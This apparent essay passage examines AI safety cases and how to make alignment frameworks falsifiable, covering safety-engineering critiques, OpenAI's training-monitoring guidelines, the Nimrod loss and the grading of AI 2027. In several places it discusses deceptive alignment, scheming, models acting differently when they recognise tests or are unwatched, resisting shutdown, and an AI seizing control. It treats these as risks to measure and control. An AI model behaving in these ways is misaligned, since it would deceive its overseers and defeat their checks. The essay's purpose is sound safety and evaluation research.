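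Buhl and colleagues left boxes blank where they had no evidence, while Anthropic filled its boxes with invented results. One advantage of the invented results is that researchers can use them to see what a real experiment would have to find. If the patterns appeared in only half the cases of misbehaviour, the argument would fail. Even a perfect result wouldn't be enough, because the developers would still have to argue that three deliberately corrupted models resemble one that became deceptive by accident.

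The disadvantage is that an invented result can look real when somebody quotes it out of context. The developers in the sketch describe their experiments in the past tense, as researchers do. Anthropic reduces this risk by formatting the imaginary developers' words differently from its own. A framework paper that mixes hypothetical results with real ones should distinguish them in a similar way.

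### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the method behind it. In safety engineering, a team starts the case at the beginning of development and revises it until the system is retired. The team identifies hazards, removes the ones it can and reduces the risk from the rest. It also records the remaining risk, which someone must take responsibility for accepting.

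Feakins and colleagues say that many AI safety cases concentrate on whether to release a finished model, which the developer calls safe because tests didn't find a problem. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but their case for safety depends on design decisions throughout development. They wouldn't call an aircraft safe because it didn't crash during tests.

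The usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI, given in the early papers, is that dangerous industries already use them. If AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use, that history is little evidence that the AI version will work.

Feakins and colleagues also find problems with how the AI papers define hazards. Some papers count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Giving a system the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it should count only when it could cause damage on that scale. They list 13 AI safety case documents, including two company policies, and say that none of the cited work on alignment safety cases has been formally peer reviewed.

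They then rebuild a case from the theoretical sketches. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The case considers two hazardous events under this claim. One involves the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The case covers controls on each event during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites research to support them.

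A separate example, on the weapons hazard, shows how a developer might deal with one risk after another. The training data contains some dangerous information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer trains the model on human feedback, which leaves some risk, and then trains it to reason about safety rules. Someone must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including any tendency to flatter users that the human feedback has encouraged. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer could treat the remaining scheming as an accepted risk.

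Feakins and colleagues call the rebuilt case a case study, but its evidence comes from published research rather than a particular system's records. It therefore shows how to organise an argument that covers a system's whole life, but not that any real system is safe. This makes it closer to a conceptual case study than to a finished safety case. The researchers describe the argument as basic and plan to develop it.

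The objection about release decisions fits AI safety cases that depend on tests of a finished model better than it fits the debate sketch, where two of the four claims concern training and the third covers what happens after release. But Buhl and colleagues start from an already trained model, so their argument doesn't cover decisions about what to put in its original training data.

Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case should involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This seems right as a description of a good safety case, but Greenblatt's worry is more about what happens when a company sets out to prove that its product is safe.

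### What AISI and OpenAI expect

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), AISI says it expects a safety case for an AI system to combine several types of evidence, including experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments for why a method works, and information about the organisation, the setting and the possible harms. It also wants evidence from people who have tried to break the system and failed. A company that reports that its testers found nothing has to show that they were skilled enough and had a good reason to try.

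A conceptual argument can be part of a safety case, but not all of it. AISI said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for the loss-of-control risks from models much more advanced than those of the time, because such a case would have to assume the results of future experiments. It still recommended writing detailed sketches. These require guesses about how a method will work, but readers can find flaws in them more easily than in a general argument.

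OpenAI went further in September 2026, after several incidents involving its agents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

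*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists three subjects the documentation should cover. The first is how the training discourages bad behaviour, including whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them. The second is containment, which the company should keep attacking to find weaknesses. The third is monitoring, with a time limit for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the training pauses automatically.

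Somebody outside the group that wrote the safety case then looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent. The training team has to respond. The senior reviewers, who include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The company should also have a plan to pause the affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

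A dissent is much like a set of defeaters written by someone with less reason to overlook them. How much it helps depends on whether dissenters get enough time and access, and on what happens to people who delay an important training run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them a good list to aspire to, but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also uneasy about listing risks one by one. A list's length isn't evidence that it is complete, so the side-claim that no hazards are missing would need its own evidence.

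Feakins and colleagues wanted safety cases to start before release, and OpenAI's guidelines partly do this because they apply to training. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is the company's own account, and outsiders would need to read the cases to judge their quality.

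### The Nimrod

A safety case can follow an official procedure and still miss the danger. In September 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan because of a fire risk that its safety case should have identified. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Haddon-Cave Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified". Anyone who counted the entries could have seen that seven out of ten hazards still needed work, even without knowing anything about fuel pipes.

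The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that their task was to use old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for gaps. The Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, another company involved, also failed to ask intelligent questions about the work.

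Thirty years of flying was real but not very strong evidence against a rare fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average. The fleet would still have about a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without losing an aircraft to it. The real fleet had also aged, so its early record was a poor guide to its later risk. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed ignoring the effects of age among the flaws of military safety cases, along with obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft.

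Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. A new name probably wouldn't have helped much if the writers had kept the same assumption.

A framework's author who starts by assuming that the design works could choose scenarios that favour it, and putting them in a safety case would make them look more official. One precaution is to publish the number of open hazards and unanswered defeaters at the top of the case, where a manager will see it before signing.

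The Review also offers one piece of evidence that safety cases can prevent accidents. According to the Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, and the aircraft wouldn't have been lost. This is an expert's judgement about what would have happened, made after the cause was known. It covers only one accident, so it can't show how often safety cases prevent others.

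The wide use of safety cases is weaker evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one common notation. This suggests that the armed forces found the notation practical, but it doesn't show how many accidents the cases prevented. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare accident rates in similar operations with and without safety cases. Even then, an industry may hire more inspectors or replace old equipment when it introduces safety cases, which would make it hard to tell how much the safety cases themselves helped.

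## How to keep a framework falsifiable before its tests are run

An untested claim is falsifiable if it is clear which results would contradict it. "The checker lets through at most 2 per cent of forged invoices" might stay untested for years because the company can't afford a trial, but a higher rate would contradict it. "The framework strengthens trust in automated payments" is harder to contradict, even with a dozen trials, because the framework doesn't define trust or specify how much it must increase.

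Authors who have only a conceptual case study can still say what evidence would prove their framework wrong. They need to do so before any results arrive, because people can usually explain away a bad result afterwards.

### How a framework escapes refutation

The easiest way is to promise something vague, such as resilience or accountability, which defenders can find in almost any outcome.

A framework can also become unfalsifiable if a layer is added after each failure. For example, a forger gets past a company's checker, so the company adds a second checker. Another forger gets past both, so the company adds a phone call to the supplier. Each addition may be sensible, but no loss can contradict the claim that layered checks protect the company, because every loss can be explained by the lack of one more layer. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies which layers it covers.

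Defenders can also blame an assumption. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions too. In the invoice example, the reasoning is:

the framework works, *and* the supplier records are accurate, *and* the manager has time to read what she approves → at most 2 per cent of forgeries succeed

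If 10 per cent succeed, at least one statement on the left is false, but the result doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief whatever happens if they change enough of their other beliefs.

When a prediction fails, blaming an assumption instead of the theory is sometimes justified. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no other planet was pulling on it and calculated where such a planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and Einstein eventually explained the oddity by replacing Newton's theory.

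The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a standard for judging such repairs in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970). A repaired theory must predict something the old version didn't, and at least some of the new predictions must turn out to be true. A repair that predicts nothing new just protects the theory. The proposal that Neptune existed met both conditions, while the proposal of Vulcan met only the first, because no such planet was found.

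Suppose 15 forgeries get past the checker in a trial, all after somebody altered a supplier's record. One defender replies that the framework was only meant for accurate records, but makes no new prediction. Another adds a rule that a clerk must phone the supplier on the old number before the first payment to a changed account. She predicts that forgeries relying on altered records will now mostly fail, and that other kinds will succeed as often as before. A second trial could prove her wrong, provided it uses new forgeries instead of the 15 she designed the rule to stop.

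Lakatos set no time limit for the new predictions to come true. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a defender could therefore always ask for more time. A company deciding whether to trust a payment system can't wait indefinitely, so a practical version of the standard needs a deadline.

### What makes a test severe

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very likely have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. The forged invoice story meets only the first condition.

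Severity depends on the exact claim as well as the test. The same trial may be good evidence that at most 10 per cent of forgeries succeed but poor evidence that at most 2 per cent do. Mayo also argues that how researchers choose what to report matters, since someone who runs many tests and publishes only the best one is likely to report a favourable result even if the claim is false.

### Turning the invoice story into a test

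The story says that the checker stopped one forgery. To make it testable, the company could commit itself to the following (all the details are invented):

| Element | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2 per cent of forged invoices lead to a payment |
| Observable | Money reaches a test account controlled by the forger |
| Comparison condition | The same forgeries with the checker switched off |
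| Threshold | 2 per cent, while holding no more than 30 of 1,000 honest invoices |
| Refuting result | Seven or more of 150 forgeries succeed, or the checker holds more than 30 honest invoices |
| Critical assumptions | The supplier records are accurate at the start, and the manager has her normal workload |
| Test author | Outside fraud specialists whom the designers neither choose nor pay |
| Deadline | 30 June; after that, the company stops citing the planned test as support |

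The honest invoices are there because a checker that blocks everything would stop every forgery. The comparison shows whether the checker adds anything. If only three of the 150 forgeries succeed with the checker off, they were too feeble to test it, so the company could agree beforehand that the trial counts only if at least 30 succeed. It should also confirm the critical assumptions before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can blame them later. (In a safety case, a possible failure of each assumption would appear as a defeater.)

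The number seven comes from a short calculation. If the true success rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the probability that all 150 fail is (1 − *p*)^150. The 95 per cent upper bound after no successes is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

So no successes would support the claim that the rate is at most 2 per cent. At a true rate of exactly 2 per cent, the company should expect three successes on average. The probability of seven or more is:

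1 − (the sum, for *k* from 0 to 6, of C(150, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(150 − *k*)) ≈ 0.032

Here C(150, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 150 attacks succeed. Since 3.2 per cent is below 5 per cent, seven successes contradict the claim at the 5 per cent level. Six would not, because six or more would happen 8.2 per cent of the time. One to six successes leave the claim undecided.

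The next table shows how often each verdict would occur at different true rates.

| True success rate | Supports the claim (0) | Leaves it open (1–6) | Contradicts it (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 78% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The trial is severe enough to catch a checker that misses one forgery in ten, but it would often fail to catch one that misses one in twenty. Even a good checker, with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, would get a clear pass only 22 per cent of the time. If the company ran 600 attacks, it could allow up to six successes and still support the claim, and the same checker would pass 61 per cent of the time.

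An open result can still support a weaker claim. After three successes in 150, the upper bound on the success rate is about 5 per cent, so the company could claim that bound and plan a larger trial to test the stronger claim.

All these figures assume that the attacks are independent, but an opponent who adapts breaks that assumption. Suppose a forger discovers on the 40th attempt that the checker approves any invoice resembling last month's. If the remaining 110 attempts exploit the same gap, 111 of the 150 succeed. A forger who never finds the gap has no successes. Neither result estimates a fixed success rate, because the rate changes once a forger finds the gap.

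Attacks can also be too similar. If the testers write 15 forgeries and make ten slight variations of each, and the variations succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only 15 attacks. No successes in 15 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent.

One way to deal with opponents who adapt is to count attackers instead of attacks. The company could give each of 20 separate teams a week and a copy of the rules, then count how many get paid. If none do, the upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is still about 14 per cent, and this bound applies only to teams with similar skill and time.

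The company could also preregister the trial by depositing the hypotheses, methods and rules of analysis in a dated public record before collecting any data. Suppose the designers privately test five versions of the checker, each with a true rate of 2 per cent, and report only the best result. The chance that at least one version gets a clean pass is 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single version. A preregistered plan that names one version and one trial would expose this selective reporting. But preregistering a weak test doesn't make it severe, and readers still have to compare the published analysis with the plan.

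### Two papers with tests still to run

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AI systems on an invented worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation that its creator runs to train humanity. The AI is supposed to protect people because humanity is what the world is for, the AI will cease to exist if the simulation stops being useful, and the creator sees everything. Habdank presents this as a hypothesis about what would make AI systems behave well, not as a claim about the universe, and reports no experiments.

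The proposed experiment compares nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training and one gets the full worldview. The other seven get the same amount of training by the same method, but with different content:

| What the rival version learns | What it would mean if it matched the full worldview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Any extra safety training would do |
| An equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment | The effect comes from the storytelling, or from the model giving the answers it thinks its trainers expect |
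| Somebody sees everything, with no consequences | Belief in being watched is enough |
| A threat of shutdown or punishment | Deterrence is enough |
| The AI's survival depends on human welfare, without a simulation | The stake is enough |
| Human flourishing matters, stated plainly | The purpose is enough |
| The worldview's commitments, stated as rules | The worldview adds nothing to the rules |

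Habdank predicts that the full worldview will do best on three outcomes: how much behaviour changes when the model thinks nobody is watching, how often it acts covertly, and whether it accepts shutdown. He also predicts that the worldview's advantage will grow with model size. He says its structure "should be reevaluated" if it fails to outperform the other trained versions, or if models use it to justify harm. The test scenario writers would have no access to the training materials, and the graders wouldn't know which version they were grading.

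Habdank names results that would count against his proposal, and the controls are unusually thorough. But he gives no margin, sample size or deadline. The seven rivals and three outcomes produce 21 comparisons, and he doesn't say what would follow if the worldview outperformed its rivals in 18 of them. He warns that a test on models that are too small could "prematurely discredit" the idea but doesn't say how small is too small, so after a failure a defender could always ask for a larger model.

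The definition of internalisation gives defenders a less obvious way to avoid refutation. Habdank counts a model as having internalised the worldview only if, among other things, its rates of deception and harm are low. If a defender claimed that the worldview works whenever a model internalises it, a model that behaved badly couldn't refute the claim, because it wouldn't count as having internalised the worldview. The comparison among the nine versions avoids this problem as long as it includes every trained model, whether or not the model internalised the worldview.

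Habdank also suggests a first round of tests that requires no training. Researchers would put each version's content in the instructions a model reads before a conversation. He rightly calls this weaker evidence, since a model may ignore the instructions or merely act as they describe. But this round takes few enough resources that the proposal could be tested soon.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early warning system modelled on banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. It covers AI systems that companies use internally. Companies and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to specialist teams. Three scores would determine how strict a company's safeguards must be. They measure how much damage a system could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and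 how stable its safe behaviour is under pressure.

In an appendix, Mehta works through a hypothetical system called Model X. Its testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to break it, but hours count for less when testers are less independent or have less access. The weighted total is 588, below the minimum of 1,000, and together with the other two scores it leads to tighter restrictions. Mehta says the thresholds are illustrative and the weights for access are placeholders, but the result depends on them. If the weight for the company's own testers rose from 0.3 to 0.65, the total would be 1,008 and Model X would pass that check. The example shows how to calculate the scores, but not whether systems with bad scores cause more trouble.

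Mehta plans to validate the framework through exercises, such as a simulated insider trying to steal a model. Organisers would measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how many of the recommended fixes people adopted, how long the breach lasted, and how good the disclosure was. As future work, Mehta suggests comparing the first two measures with results under current arrangements.

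He says he intends the scores to be "calibrated and falsified" through these exercises, but doesn't say which result would falsify them. A bad result would instead lead to revised scores and response plans. He leaves success criteria for a later roadmap. He could make the proposal refutable now by predicting, for example, that in 20 exercises run by outsiders, teams using the system will sort reports at least twice as fast as teams without it. That would test only the reporting. To test the scores, researchers would have to check whether the scores predict which systems later have incidents.

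| Element | Habdank | Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Three main outcomes | Four measures |
| Comparison condition | Eight other versions of the model | Current arrangements, for two measures |
| Threshold | None | None for the exercises |
| Refuting result | Another trained version does as well | None |
| Critical assumptions | The model is large enough and the worldview takes hold | Governments are receptive, companies comply and the scores are usable |
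| Test author | Scenario writers kept apart from the training materials | Unspecified |
| Deadline | None | None |

### Scoring a story

A narrative can be specific enough to score. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company towards superintelligence and includes many dates and figures. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out details gives people specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely.

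Early the next year, the group scored its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It assigned each numerical prediction a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality moved as fast as the story. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
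| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score started at 72 per cent, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Overall, the group put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

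The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while treating all 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That choice is reasonable and made the forecast look worse, but readers would have less reason to question it if the group had announced it when it published the story.

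A single prediction can also have two scores, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but 66 per cent of the pace in its originally published graph, which contained a mistake.

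The AI Futures Project regraded itself in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the difference from the earlier grade may come from the grading, since the group had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where coding had fallen far behind. Its largest error was on public interest in AI, and it wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. It also acknowledged that the story was clearly wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026.

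In the same update, the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow development down. But if a milestone doesn't arrive on time, a defender of the forecasts can now blame a slowdown, so somebody would have to define how much slowing counts as a valid excuse.

By November, one of the group's forecasts had gone wrong in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this much acceleration less than a 4 per cent chance. They said the model was wrong, looked for reasons, and moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.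 Because they had published a probability, everyone could see that the model had failed. Outsiders can't check the acceleration as easily because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report.

Outsiders may also use a different measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that systems have an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks they can complete by a factor of more than 100. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's measure and warned that real work might differ. Both grades could therefore be accurate, since they describe different things.

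It is easy to be too generous when grading one's own forecast or a colleague's, even without intending to mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, says of a forecast that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, made in 2021: "He got it all right." It then lists several things he got wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that also grades its own predictions, leaves less room for generosity by giving each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and never editing the wording. It recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its latest ten predictions, and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider graded a different forecast and also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

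If events go in the predicted direction but more slowly, the AI Futures Project stretches its timetable. It doesn't say how slow progress would have to be for the whole scenario to count as wrong, and better grading wouldn't fix that. The predictions that matter most for safety are also the hardest to score. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, one reader pointed out that the group could grade revenue and test scores but not whether a model was aligned.

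### When the real test is too dangerous or impossible

Most frameworks depend on smaller claims that people can test now, even when the main claim is about systems that don't exist yet or that nobody could safely test. Some authors will object that they can't name a test for such a framework, and they are right about the main claim. To find out whether a framework stops a superhuman system from seizing control, someone would have to give such a system the opportunity, and if the framework failed, there might be no second trial.

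Researchers can use proxies, such as weaker models, simulated environments, or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Habdank, for example, wants to test whether his worldview takes hold in models that already have harmful goals. But a proxy may lack the ability that makes the real system dangerous, and a model may behave well because it detects the test. Authors who would cite a success on a small model as support should accept a failure on the same model as evidence against their framework, or say beforehand which models are large enough to count.

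Engineers can separately test components such as the alarm, the off switch and the person who approves requests. But they also have to test them together, in case the components share a weakness. For example, the agent and the checker might both miss the same forgeries.

Researchers can also test some of a framework's assumptions before the dangerous system exists. The off-switch game depends on how often people wrongly approve a machine's proposals, and researchers can measure this with today's managers and software. A bad result could be enough to reject a framework, but a good result is weaker evidence in its favor. People may make more mistakes when a much more capable system is trying to persuade them, and researchers can test only the assumptions someone has thought to list.

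None of these methods can show how often very rare failures happen. To support a claim that fewer than one session in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, testers would need about 30,000 independent sessions without a catastrophe. Nobody should run those sessions with a system that might cause one, and running them with a harmless substitute would show only that the substitute is safe. An author can claim that the components and assumptions passed their tests, but should call the catastrophe rate a guess.
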